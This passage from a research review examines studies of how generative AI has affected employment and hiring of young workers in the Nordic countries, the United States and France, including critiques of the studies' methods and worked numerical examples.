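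That conclusion is sound for the overall decline but much less secure for the extra decline in exposed occupations. When the researchers replaced DAIOE with the scores from Eloundou and colleagues, the change after the rate rise shrank to −0.022, while the change after ChatGPT's release grew to −0.096 and became significant. The two measures put 85% of occupations in the same exposure quartile, so the timing of the extra decline depends on how they classify the other 15%.

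Another of their checks raises doubts. To see whether exposed occupations are unusually sensitive to interest rates, the researchers measured how much each occupation's advertisements changed between the first three months of 2022 and May to November of that year. The change was almost uncorrelated with AI exposure (0.04). They read this as a sign that interest rates and AI work through separate channels, but it also suggests that advertisements for exposed occupations did not fall much further than those for others just after the first rate rise. The 12% compares April to November 2022 with the average since January 2020, so some of the divergence may have begun before the rate rise.

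The estimate for *b* also does not separate the effect of AI from any delayed effect of interest rate rises on exposed occupations. The Riksbank kept raising its policy rate until September 2023, taking it from 0% to 4%.

After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for exposed occupations that people can't easily do from home fell another 21%, while those for exposed occupations that people can do from home did not fall any further. The remote-work explanation does not easily account for this difference.

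### Young workers within Swedish employers

Lodefalk and colleagues measured employment using employers' monthly tax declarations from January 2019 to June 2025. Following the Stanford team's method, they compared, within each firm, the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the rest.

The next table gives the results as approximate percentages. The first column is the average change after ChatGPT's release, beyond any change after the first rate rise. The second compares the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2022.

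| Age | Average since December 2022 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −1.0 | −5.5 |
| 26–30 | 0.0 | −4.9 |
| 31–34 | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 41–49 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 50 and over | +1.0 | +1.3 |

The averages are small because the decline came late. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the gap stayed close to zero through 2023, then reached 2.9% in the first half of 2024 and 5.5% a year later. This timing fits the spread of AI products for companies better than it fits interest rates, which the Riksbank began to cut in May 2024.

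The gain among workers over 50 is weak evidence that AI helps experienced staff. Their employment in exposed occupations had been rising relative to other occupations since 2019, and that trend alone would have produced a gain of 1.9%, more than the 1.3% observed.

The figures come from the paper's version of 16 March 2026. In an article for ProMarket, Lodefalk and colleagues repeat the 5.5% estimate, with a confidence interval of 4.9% to 5.8%. They add that the decline came almost entirely from hiring, since the change in separations was about a quarter as large. The average decline since ChatGPT's release was 1.6% for young women and 0.7% for young men. Women's concentration in jobs such as payroll administration accounts for a third of that difference according to the paper, and about two fifths according to the article.

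The narrow interval understates the real uncertainty for two reasons. First, some employers have no young staff in exposed jobs, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers added 1 to every count before taking logs. This matters little for large counts, but about 70% of the counts for workers aged 22 to 25 are zero, and the rest average six people.

Suppose seven employers have no young workers in exposed jobs, and three have six each and then lose one. The number of young workers falls from 18 to 15, or 17%. In the study's measure, the change is log 6 − log 7 = −0.154 for each of the three employers and zero for the other seven, so the average is −0.046. A 17% fall in jobs therefore looks like a fall of less than 5%. The actual decline in Sweden could be considerably larger than the estimated 5.5%, which isn't on the same scale as ADP's 19%. Lodefalk and colleagues plan to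 repeat the estimate with the Poisson method that the Stanford team used, which can handle zeros.

By early 2025, the number of young workers in exposed occupations appeared to be 44% lower than in October 2022, but the actual decline may be smaller. The register that supplies occupations ends in 2023, and the study assigns each worker their most recent recorded occupation, so a student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 may still count as a shop worker. According to the paper's appendix, lost matches to occupation records explain part of the raw decline since 2024.

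Outdated occupations could also distort the comparison within employers. The error would be largest for young people, who change occupation most often, and would grow each month after 2023. The researchers attribute this same pattern to AI. They note that only 13% of young people who first appeared in the data in 2023 worked in the most exposed quarter, which limits the distortion from missing newcomers. But the figure does not account for people who moved from a student job to a professional one. Newer occupation records would help show which explanation is right.

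### The same design in Norway and Finland

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses more recent data, covering private-sector employees in Norway from January 2021 to February 2026. It compares the most and least exposed quintiles of occupations, as ranked by the Eloundou scores. Among all workers aged 21 to 60, employment had grown since October 2022 by 0.1% in the most exposed quintile and 0.3% in the least exposed. The difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

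There was no decline among workers aged 21 to 30 either. After ChatGPT's release, their employment in the most exposed quintile was on average about 2% higher relative to the least exposed quintile, with a 95% interval from −2% to +7%. Comparing quintiles within the same firm gave an estimate of about +1%.

Hernæs and Kostøl call this a relatively precise null. That precision assumes that the two quintiles would otherwise have moved in parallel, which they had not done before ChatGPT's release. The researchers therefore recalculated the interval, allowing the quintiles to diverge for other reasons by as much as they had in the worst period before the release. The resulting interval of −38% to +74% rules out very little.

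The Norwegian study also includes an analysis designed to match the American one, limited to full-time workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with at least ten employees in every age group. In this sample, the most exposed quintile tracked the least exposed until early 2025 and then fell behind. By February 2026 the gap was about 35 log points, or 30%. The average difference over the whole period since ChatGPT's release was only about −3%, with an interval from −14% to +8%. The late gap is larger than any the Stanford team reports, but it rests on ten months of data from a small group of firms, so more Norwegian data are needed before it can be treated as a finding.

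A second Norwegian register study supports the earlier part of this account. Economists Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono found a slight but statistically insignificant decline among exposed workers aged 22 to 25, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026). Their data end in March 2025, just before the gap opened in the other study.

Young workers appear to have done worse in software development than in exposed occupations in general. Hernæs and Kostøl found that the share of Norwegians aged 21 to 30 working as software developers fell by about 18% after October 2022, while employment of developers in their thirties and fifties kept rising. Young customer service agents also did worse than older ones. In October 2026, Rognsvåg (2026) reported newer figures from the two economists' public dashboard in *Vil utdanne juniorer som kan gå rett inn i seniorjobber*.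 Employment of developers under 30 had fallen by 14 points, while it had risen by 20 points among those aged 31 to 40 and those over 50.

These figures are consistent with the flat result for the whole quintile, which also includes many sales and finance jobs where youth employment apparently held steady. A study of only programmers in Norway would find a pattern much like the American one, so a study's conclusion can depend heavily on which occupations it covers.

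*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) repeats the Stanford analysis on private-sector workers in Finland up to September 2025. The data cover an average of 1.29 million people a month. The paper divides workers into the same six age groups and uses both the Eloundou scores and measures based on conversations with Claude.

Employment of workers aged 26 to 30 declined slightly after 2023, but by similar amounts in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment of those aged 22 to 25 varied with the seasons but stayed near its 2022 level. Employment of workers over 50 rose by nearly 20%, also with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. When Kauhanen and Rouvinen compared occupations within the same firm, young workers' employment had, if anything, grown slightly in the more exposed groups. Distinguishing uses of Claude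 that automate work from uses that complement it did not change the results.

The Finnish paper presents its estimates only as graphs, without coefficients, so it is hard to say how large a decline could have gone undetected. Its within-firm comparison includes only firms with at least ten employees in every age group each month, and a country of Finland's size has few such firms.

The result agrees with the same researchers' earlier work, which they published as a journal article in 2025. *The Effects of Generative AI Are Not Yet Visible* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2024) compared exposed occupations with others over the 20 months after ChatGPT's release. Employment changed similarly in both groups, but earnings rose faster in the exposed occupations. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, puts the estimated gain at €78 a month. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggested that AI had made exposed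 workers more productive and so increased demand for them. The 2026 study found no lasting difference in earnings, so the gain may have been temporary or specific to the earlier method.

### Danish adopters and non-adopters

The Swedish, Norwegian and Finnish studies infer AI's effect from workers' occupations. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers in Denmark whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it.

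The researchers chose 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, office clerks, journalists and teachers. For each occupation, they selected workplaces at random and invited all staff in that occupation through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. They invited 115,000 people to each of two survey rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024. In the second round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark identifies people by a coded version of their social security number, so the researchers could link each person's answers to their monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

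Humlum and Vestergaard then used a difference-in-differences design to compare adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots became available. The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. They also found no effect among daily users or in any of the 11 occupations.

This comparison is weak evidence about graduates looking for a first job, since the survey went to people who already worked in these occupations. A second comparison, between workplaces, is more informative. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their early-career staff by more than other workplaces. They also did not differ in total employment, wage bills, or the mix of people they hired and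 lost. The same was true of workplaces that also provided company chatbots and training.

This is the strongest Nordic evidence against the claim that firms stopped hiring beginners after adopting AI. It conflicts with American evidence from *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), which identified adopters from job advertisements instead of asking their staff.

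The Danish comparison would still miss some effects of AI. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, and encouragement from employers nearly doubled that share. The study therefore compares heavier use with lighter use, rather than with no use. Suppose use is 80% at workplaces that encouraged it and 40% at the others. Even if moving from no use to full use cut employment by 5%, employment at the two kinds of workplace would differ by only 2%. The comparison would also miss a cut in junior hiring that spread across all employers, for example because managers everywhere expected AI to take over some of the work.

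Daily use was also uncommon when the study ended, ranging from about 7% of workers at workplaces without any employer initiative to 28% where employers combined encouragement, company chatbots and training. In that last group, 19% of workers said AI saved them more than an hour a day.

The survey found more change in what people do at work. About 8% of chatbot users at workplaces without initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with roughly 17% at workplaces with them. These tasks included drafting material with AI, checking its output, and writing rules for its use. Some workers who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks. Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, which may explain how AI can save time without reducing recorded hours.

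Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but the movers were too few to raise the average. Chatbots may not have caused the moves, since people who seek out new tools may also be more likely to seek out better jobs.

### Why the results differ

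The table shows the main result for young workers in each country. The Norwegian study has two rows because its results differ by age group.

| Country | Data end | Age group | Comparison | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | June 2025 | 22–25 | Exposed and other occupations at the same employer | −5.5% by early 2025 | −5.8% to −4.9% |
| Norway | February 2026 | 21–30 | Most and least exposed quintiles | +2% on average | −2% to +7% |
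| Norway | February 2026 | 22–25 | Most and least exposed quintiles at the same firm | −3% on average, about −30% at the end | −14% to +8% for the average |
| Finland | September 2025 | 22–25 and 26–30 | Exposure quintiles at the same firm | No decline | Shown only in graphs |
| Denmark | December 2024 | Early-career workers | Workplaces that do and do not encourage chatbots | No difference in employment | Excludes "even modest changes" |

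The Danish results differ from those of the other countries mainly because they are based on AI adoption instead of exposure. Humlum and Vestergaard found a decline like Sweden's when they sorted workers by exposure, but not when they estimated the effect of adoption. Swedish researchers might find the same if they could identify which employers use AI, but Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this information.

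Levels of AI use do not explain why Sweden and Finland differ. Kauhanen and Rouvinen report that 37% of employed Finns used generative AI at work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. Norwegian SciTech News reports 35% for Norway in the same year and calls that the highest in Europe, so the two figures must come from different surveys or definitions. Even so, Finns were not obviously slow to adopt AI.

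The studies disagree partly because their data end at different times. The Danish data stop in December 2024 and those in the second Norwegian study stop in March 2025, so both would miss a decline that began in spring 2025. But Sweden's decline was visible by the first half of 2024, and the Finnish data show no decline even though they run more than a year past that point.

Age groups might matter too, because Nordic students graduate late. Half of Swedish graduates finish at 27 or 28 or later, and only 20% of Finnish entrants to bachelor's programmes come straight from school, compared with over 90% in the United States. A group aged 22 to 25 therefore contains fewer people starting professional careers than in American data. The late twenties should be more informative, but the results for that group also differ between countries. Workers aged 26 to 30 lost 4.9% in Sweden, while in Finland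 they did about equally well at every level of exposure.

Dismissal rules are a popular explanation for the decline in young workers' employment, though the strength of job protection has no consistent relation to the size of the decline across the four countries. The Swedish decline came from reduced hiring, so the main reason cannot be Sweden's rule that employers must generally dismiss the most recent hires first, which makes cuts fall on the young. Protection could still work indirectly, since employers who find it hard to dismiss people may stop recruiting instead. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that stricter protection helps to explain why Finland escaped the American pattern, but they also note that Denmark protects jobs about as weakly as the United States and its AI adopters still didn't cut staff. Norway has strong protection and showed no gap until 2025.

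The business cycle is harder to rule out as an explanation. Norway's central bank raised its rate from zero in September 2021 to 4.5% by January 2024, and Sweden's Riksbank went from zero to 4% in less time. Controlling for each employer does not remove the effect of a hiring freeze aimed at particular staff, such as programmers. A decline in 2024 or 2025 may also be the delayed result of an earlier cut in hiring. But interest rates alone would not explain why employers favoured some of their young staff over others only from 2024, after the Riksbank had stopped raising rates.

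Young people's own choices could also explain the difference between Sweden and Finland. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite research on Swiss apprenticeships, where applicants searched less for vacancies in office and language-heavy occupations after ChatGPT's release. If young Swedes avoided such jobs more than young Finns did, employment would diverge even if employers in both countries wanted the same number of beginners. None of the four studies has data on applications, so they can't test this.

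Lodefalk and colleagues tried to reproduce the Finnish result in Swedish data. They reweighted their sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish study's measure of AI exposure, but the Swedish decline barely changed. Differences in hiring practice, vocational training or the data themselves could still explain why the results differ. The outdated occupation codes are especially important to check because they affect the Swedish figures from 2024, when the decline began.

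## Firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not

Studies of AI exposure examine whether beginners have done worse in occupations where AI could do more of the work. Firm comparisons examine whether employers that adopt AI go on to employ fewer beginners than similar employers that don't. The results can differ. If every bank stopped hiring junior analysts in 2023 because business was slow, employment in an exposed occupation would fall, but no further at banks that used AI than at other banks. If banks with AI cut their analysts and the other banks hired them, employment in the occupation would look unaffected even though AI had changed where the analysts worked.

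In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut early-career staff more than other workplaces did. But in the United States, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopting firms fell about 9% relative to other firms. Most other studies of adopters find little or no job loss, though few count beginners separately.

### How job advertisements identify adopters

There is no public list of American firms that use AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for firms that had tried to recruit someone to introduce it. They searched 198.8 million job advertisements posted since 2021 and found about 603,000 that contained terms such as "large language model" or "prompt engineering". They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 in which the employer wanted someone to build or run generative AI in its operations. In the May 2026 version of their paper, a firm counts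 as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025. Of the 281,111 firms in the sample, 10,433 (3.7%) are adopters, and they have 16% of the jobs.

Before 2023, about 30 firms a month posted their first advertisement of this kind. The number rose to 456 in August 2023, then settled at around 400 a month, and reached 574 in March 2025.

The employment figures come from Revelio Labs' online CVs and use the same definition of junior roles as the remote-work study. The main analysis leaves out about 800 of the largest firms, but adding them back as adopters gives a similar result.

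Adopters were unlike other firms long before they adopted anything, as these averages for 2015 to 2025 show.

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Employees per firm | 546 | 108 |
| Junior share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Firms in information or professional services | 52% | 22% |
| Firms with headquarters in California | 20% | 14% |

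The researchers checked the classification by searching 18.3 million job descriptions that workers had written for their own profiles. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. The advertisements therefore seem to identify firms where AI use grew faster.

### Junior employment at adopting firms

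From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed nearly the same path at adopters and other firms. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to other firms, six quarters later. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. A triple-difference estimate comparing junior and senior staff, which includes firm-time effects and allows separate junior and senior trends in each broad sector, also shows a fall of about 9%.

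Hosseini and Lichtinger explain the difference with a model in which juniors do a firm's simpler tasks and seniors its harder ones. If the firm's output stays the same, AI changes the number of juniors it needs in three ways:

change in juniors = − work that AI takes over − labour saved on the remaining work + work that juniors take over from seniors

Suppose a firm has ten juniors and AI takes over the work of three. The other seven become 20% more productive, and the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so 5.8 people can now do their work. If one junior using AI can also do work that used to need a senior, the firm needs 6.8 juniors. This helps to explain how a firm could need fewer juniors even though experiments often find that AI helps inexperienced workers most. Those experiments keep each person's tasks the same, so they miss the work that disappears.

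To test the model, the researchers listed the tasks in 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, adopters removed exposed tasks from junior advertisements somewhat more than other firms did. This difference was only marginally significant, and senior advertisements showed no such pattern. The researchers found no sign of senior tasks moving into junior roles, the one part of the model that would create work for beginners. Wang and colleagues also found employers rewriting junior jobs, but they did not compare adopters with other firms.

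Most of the fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring. From 2023, adopters hired about 4 fewer juniors a quarter relative to other firms. This reduction was closer to 25% than to the roughly 80% the paper reports, because the paper's descriptive figures show that adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior. The 80% figure is based on an average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter before 2023, which appears to be the average for all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as the rest.

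The smaller figure is also consistent with the fall in employment. Departures of juniors fell by 1.1 a quarter, so adopters had a net loss of about 2.9 juniors a quarter. Over six quarters, that comes to about 17 of a firm's roughly 225 juniors, or 8%. Promotions out of junior roles rose too little to matter.

### Timing and the hiring boom

In the 9% estimate, a firm counts as an adopter for the whole study period, even if it first advertised for AI staff in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also tracked employment before and after each firm's first advertisement. In the two years before the advertisement, junior employment at these firms did not differ significantly from junior employment at other firms. It began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after eight quarters. Senior employment did not fall.

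The two estimates are hard to reconcile, even though both show junior employment falling at adopters. The first method shows a 9% fall by the third quarter of 2024. At that point, no firm that adopted in 2023 or later was more than six quarters past its first advertisement, and many adopters had not yet posted one. If each firm had followed the path shown by the second method, average junior employment at adopters would have been only about 2% lower by then, according to a rough calculation from the paper's monthly counts. Most of the 9% fall must therefore have occurred before firms advertised or soon afterwards, yet the second method shows no fall before the advertisement. The methods weight firms differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the early part of the fall may have had little to do with adoption.

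Other things changed at these firms in 2023. The researchers checked whether adopters are unusually sensitive to interest rates by measuring how they had responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy between 2015 and 2021. After a surprise tightening, adopters' total employment grew slightly more than other firms', and junior employment showed no clear difference. This is evidence against interest rates as the explanation, but rate rises in those years were smaller and slower than those of 2022 and 2023.

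They also argue that if the losses were a correction after the pandemic hiring boom, junior employment at adopters should have grown unusually fast beforehand, and they find no such growth. This holds for junior employment as a whole, but not for the exposed junior roles where the losses were concentrated. Between early 2018 and late 2022, junior employment in highly exposed occupations grew relative to less exposed ones by about 14 log points more at adopters than at other firms. Half of that gain was gone by early 2025. Senior employment in exposed occupations kept growing, so a correction would have to have affected only juniors. However, a firm that hired too many junior programmers and then stopped recruiting them would produce much the same pattern.

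### Industries and universities

Adopters cut junior hiring in all seven sectors that Hosseini and Lichtinger examined separately: manufacturing, wholesale and retail trade, information, finance, professional services, education, and health care. The relative decline is statistically significant in each sector, while senior hiring held steady or rose slightly. This makes it hard to attribute the result to the slump in technology alone. The slump may still explain part of it, because a retailer that advertises for AI engineers probably has a large software department, which may have overhired too.

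The effect also varied with where junior staff had studied. A language model rated each university from tier 1, for the world's most elite institutions, to tier 5, for those with minimal entry requirements. Junior employment fell most for people from tier 3, the strong national and regional universities. It fell less for tiers 2 and 4, and least for tiers 1 and 5.

Exposure to AI can't explain this U shape. Juniors from tier 1 worked in the most exposed jobs, with an average score of 0.52, compared with 0.43 for tier 3 and 0.39 for tier 5, so they should have lost the most if exposure were all that mattered. Estimated pay follows the same order, from about $86,000 for tier 1 to $64,000 for tier 3 and $52,000 for tier 5. Perhaps firms still compete for the most sought-after graduates and don't find it worthwhile to replace the lowest-paid ones, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

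### Adopters that kept or added staff

Some studies of adopters point the other way. Baird and colleagues (2026) found that adopting Copilot, a tool that suggests and writes computer code, was associated with more entry-level hiring of software staff. Other studies have found some of the steepest falls in young workers' employment in programming, and Meng and Chen treat the Copilot result as a reason not to assume that AI always reduces early-career employment. The association does not show that Copilot caused the hiring, because a firm that plans to recruit programmers has good reason to buy tools for them.

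Hampole and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied which tasks firms applied AI to between 2010 and 2023. They used a language model to find descriptions of AI projects in workers' CVs and matched these to the standard list of occupational tasks. Firms reduced their demand for work that was more exposed to AI, but they became more productive and expanded employment elsewhere, so total headcount changed little. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model leaves out this expansion because it holds output fixed. But Hampole and colleagues mostly cover older kinds of AI, and total headcount could stay steady while firms shifted from junior to senior staff.

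*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity at firms in Europe by 4% without reducing their employment. The productivity gains were concentrated in medium and large firms. Adopters were also more innovative and paid higher wages. The employment estimate covers all staff, so it is much stronger evidence against general job losses than against a cut in junior hiring.

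In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues made a similar comparison in the United States, linking firms' answers to Census Bureau questions about AI in 2022 and 2023 to their employees' annual wage records. Workers exposed to AI gained relative to those who were not. Their explanation is that AI systems need data that workers produce, so a firm that adopts AI may also need more of those workers. But the surveys date from the first year or so of generative AI, and following people who already have jobs shows little about those whom a firm never hired.

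In a four-country survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (May 2026) surveyed 734 American executives, who also expected a small fall in employment in the near term. Most firms had done little more than buy AI subscriptions. Larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, while smaller companies were more likely to expect growth in technical jobs.

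A small effect on total employment can be a large one for entry-level workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of all employees, as in ADP's sample, and a 0.7% cut in total employment fell entirely on them, they would lose more than 9% of their jobs.

Executives' answers may also be biased. Brookings points out that a chief executive would find it less embarrassing to blame AI for a hiring freeze than to admit overhiring after the pandemic. Since this would lead executives to overstate AI's effect, the fact that most report none is stronger evidence. But executives may not notice when managers leave junior posts unfilled one by one.

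### Four sources of bias

These studies disagree partly because it is hard to find a fair comparison for adopters. *AI and Labor Around the World* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) identifies four problems: firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption badly, firms may cut hiring in anticipation of AI, and workers and sales move between firms.

Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, adopters may have been going to grow faster or slower than other firms anyway. Suppose a software company wins a large contract, buys AI tools and hires 20 graduates to do the work. The hiring would count as an effect of AI even though the contract caused it, so the comparison would understate any harm to entry-level workers. Earlier research suggests that this happens, since American firms that invested in AI during the 2010s grew faster in both sales and employment. If the company had instead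 hired too many graduates in 2021 and turned to AI in 2023 while cutting costs, the comparison would overstate the harm, because the correction for overhiring would count as an effect of AI.

Remote work could also make AI's effect look larger than it is, because it may itself have reduced junior hiring. Schubert's *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) links remote hiring to subsequent AI adoption, partly because firms had invested in data systems, remote access and security for remote work, which made AI easier to introduce. Hosseini and Lichtinger's controls for sector and seniority remove trends that all firms in a sector share, but not differences between remote and office-based firms in the same sector.

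Poor measurement of adoption usually pushes the estimated effect towards zero. If every junior at an accounting firm uses a chatbot but the firm has not advertised for AI staff, the job-posting method counts it as a non-adopter. Any cut in its junior hiring then lowers the figure for the comparison group.

Counting AI users as non-adopters could make the measured fall in junior employment too small. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, while the advertisements identify 3.7%. If both figures applied to the same firms, about 15% of those counted as non-adopters would be users. If these users cut junior employment as much as the known adopters did, a measured fall of 9% would mean a true fall of roughly 11%. The bias would have been smaller in 2023 and 2024, when fewer firms used AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger got a similar result when they added firms whose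 staff described themselves as introducing AI.

But the error may not be random. A firm that advertises for specialists to introduce AI may also be reorganising in other ways, such as by replacing generalist trainees with experienced engineers, in which case the method overstates the effect of AI itself. Spending records avoid some of these problems. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses payments by thousands of companies to AI providers, but it compares them with spending on online freelancers, not with the number of junior employees. Chandar (2025) writes in *AI and Labor Markets* that the field still needs better data on firms' adoption of AI.

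Firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI, which affects the date from which researchers should measure. In May 2023, IBM's chief executive said the company expected to pause hiring for roles that AI could replace in the coming years, about 7,800 jobs in all. If a firm like that stops recruiting juniors in 2023 and introduces its AI system in 2024, a study that measures from 2024 will include the cut in its baseline and understate the effect. A study will also understate the effect if firms that never adopt AI hire less because they expect to adopt it, since employment in the comparison group then falls too.

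Hosseini and Lichtinger favour the explanation that junior employment began to fall early because firms anticipated automation. In their model, a firm that finds dismissals costly hires fewer juniors as soon as it expects to automate their work. Executives were certainly thinking about AI, as mentions of it on American companies' earnings calls had tripled by the second quarter of 2023, but the researchers can't observe what the firms in their sample expected. They add that the fall may be temporary if firms overestimated what AI would soon be able to do.

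The comparison can be biased in either direction when sales or workers move between firms. For example, two accounting firms might each employ 100 juniors. If one adopts AI, lowers its prices and takes clients from the other, it might keep its 100 juniors while its rival cuts to 90. The adopter would then have 11% more juniors than its rival, so AI would appear to protect beginners even though ten junior jobs had gone. If the adopter instead hired ten fewer juniors and those ten people found jobs at its rival, the adopter would have 90 juniors and the rival 110. The adopter would then have 18% fewer juniors than its rival, although the total number of junior jobs had not changed.

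The 9% estimate doesn't directly show how many junior jobs were lost. Based on the paper's averages, adopters employ about one in eight juniors in the sample. If nothing had changed at other firms, a 9% fall at adopters would have reduced junior employment in the whole sample by about 1%. The true change could be close to zero if other firms hired the people adopters didn't. It could also be much larger if adopters took business from their competitors or if both kinds of firms cut junior hiring because of AI.

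## Young workers' hiring in France, Britain and Canada

Most studies of young workers count how many have jobs, and that count can stay level while hiring falls. French records, however, show when permanent contracts start and end. Employers in France have cut permanent hiring of people in their twenties much more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, yet total employment at firms that use AI heavily has not clearly changed. In Britain, firms with AI-exposed workforces have reduced junior employment, but taxes on employment rose during the same period. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was holding it back.

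### Permanent contracts in France

The main French evidence is a joint study by the Banque de France, the country's central bank, and the business school HEC Paris. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) tracked the start and end of permanent contracts in more than 1,500 occupations from January 2019 to March 2026. These contracts have no fixed end date and are the standard form of secure employment in France.

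According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers measured AI exposure by using a language model to rate how well AI could do the tasks that the French public employment service lists for each occupation. The ratings took into account the expertise a task requires and whether it involves being physically present or dealing with people. The most exposed occupations include translators, journalists, word-processing operators and managers who carry out economic or financial studies.

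The table shows the changes for people aged 21 to 29 between November 2022 and March 2026.

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts that ended | −23% | −6% |

Permanent hires in the most exposed occupations were therefore about 22% lower than if they had kept pace with hires in the least exposed ones (1 − 0.717 ÷ 0.925). Le Monde Informatique puts the loss at about 75,000 hires a year. If that figure covers the whole 28.3% fall, about 20,000 of those hires would have been lost even if hiring had fallen at the same rate as in the least exposed occupations. AI might explain the other 55,000.

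In France, hiring in the most exposed occupations fell behind hiring in the least exposed by 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties and 3.8 points for older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). This age difference in hiring is more informative than a similar one in employment. An equal cut in hiring at every age can reduce employment more among the young, but it can't explain why their hiring gap is much larger.

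Meng and Chen, by contrast, found in American employer records that hiring in exposed industries had fallen about equally for young and older workers. Their data are grouped by industry and include temporary jobs, while the French data are grouped by occupation and include only permanent contracts. French and American employers may therefore have behaved more alike than the results suggest.

An age gap in hiring could still have causes other than AI. Employers hire more beginners when applicants are scarce and go back to experienced people when applicants are plentiful. November 2022 came near the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom, so some of the fall in young workers' hiring since then may be a return to normal. The European Central Bank had also started to raise interest rates in July 2022. A comparison that starts in November 2022 cannot separate these causes from AI.

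### How hiring can fall while headcount holds

Headcount can stay nearly level if hires and departures fall together. The example below applies the French percentages to an invented workforce that had a steady 1,000 permanent employees in their twenties before 2022.

| Per year | Before | After, most exposed | After, least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 350 | 251 | 324 |
| Contracts that end | 230 | 177 | 216 |
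| Employees who turn 30 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Change in number of young employees | 0 | −46 | −12 |

In the most exposed occupations, hires fall by 99 a year, but the number of young employees falls by only 46 because 53 people who would normally have left stay in their jobs. If departures had not fallen, the number of young employees would have dropped by about 10%. In a company with 5,000 employees of all ages, a loss of 46 is less than 1% of staff, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary business fluctuations.

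According to the Banque de France, total employment at firms that report intensive AI use does not differ significantly from total employment at other firms. The number of young people in exposed occupations could still have fallen by several percent without showing up in that total.

The same arithmetic applies to studies that found no clear effect on employment in other countries, such as Facius and Iacono's *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* in Norway. A study could find no clear effect even if first jobs had become harder to get, as long as people who already had jobs were staying in them longer.

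Meng and Chen distinguish three ways a firm can end up with fewer young staff: it can stop recruiting, leave posts empty when people go, or end young workers' jobs sooner. The third is unlikely to be the main cause in France, because it would raise the number of contracts that end, and that number fell. Meng and Chen cite Palladino and colleagues (2026) for the French pattern of fewer hires and fewer endings, but Palladino also co-wrote the Banque de France study, so this isn't independent confirmation.

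It is harder to tell whether hiring fell because departures did or the other way round. A firm that replaces everyone who leaves will hire fewer people when fewer leave, even if it wants as many staff as before. In the invented company, this alone would account for 53 of the 99 missing hires. But new recruits are the most likely to leave, often during their trial period, so a cut in hiring soon reduces departures. And when few firms are recruiting, people who might have changed jobs stay where they are. AI or a weak economy could have started this cycle by making employers recruit less.

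Counting permanent contracts shows changes in job security that a headcount misses. Suppose a publisher used to hire four young translators a year on permanent contracts and now hires two of them on fixed-term contracts instead. Its headcount is unchanged, but two of the four jobs are less secure. However, a count of permanent contracts leaves out the apprenticeships and fixed-term jobs in which many French careers begin. If employers tried people out for longer before giving them permanent contracts, the figures would show a fall in hiring even though the same people were at work.

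### AI use at French firms

To compare heavy AI users with other firms, the researchers linked the contract records to a Banque de France survey. In early 2026, 67% of firms with at least 20 employees said they used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The share ranged from 64% of firms with 20 to 49 employees to more than 80% of those with at least 500. These figures are not directly comparable with the US Census Bureau's 18% for the winter of 2025–26, because the French survey leaves out the smallest firms, as well as shops, wholesalers and banks, and counts firms that are only experimenting.

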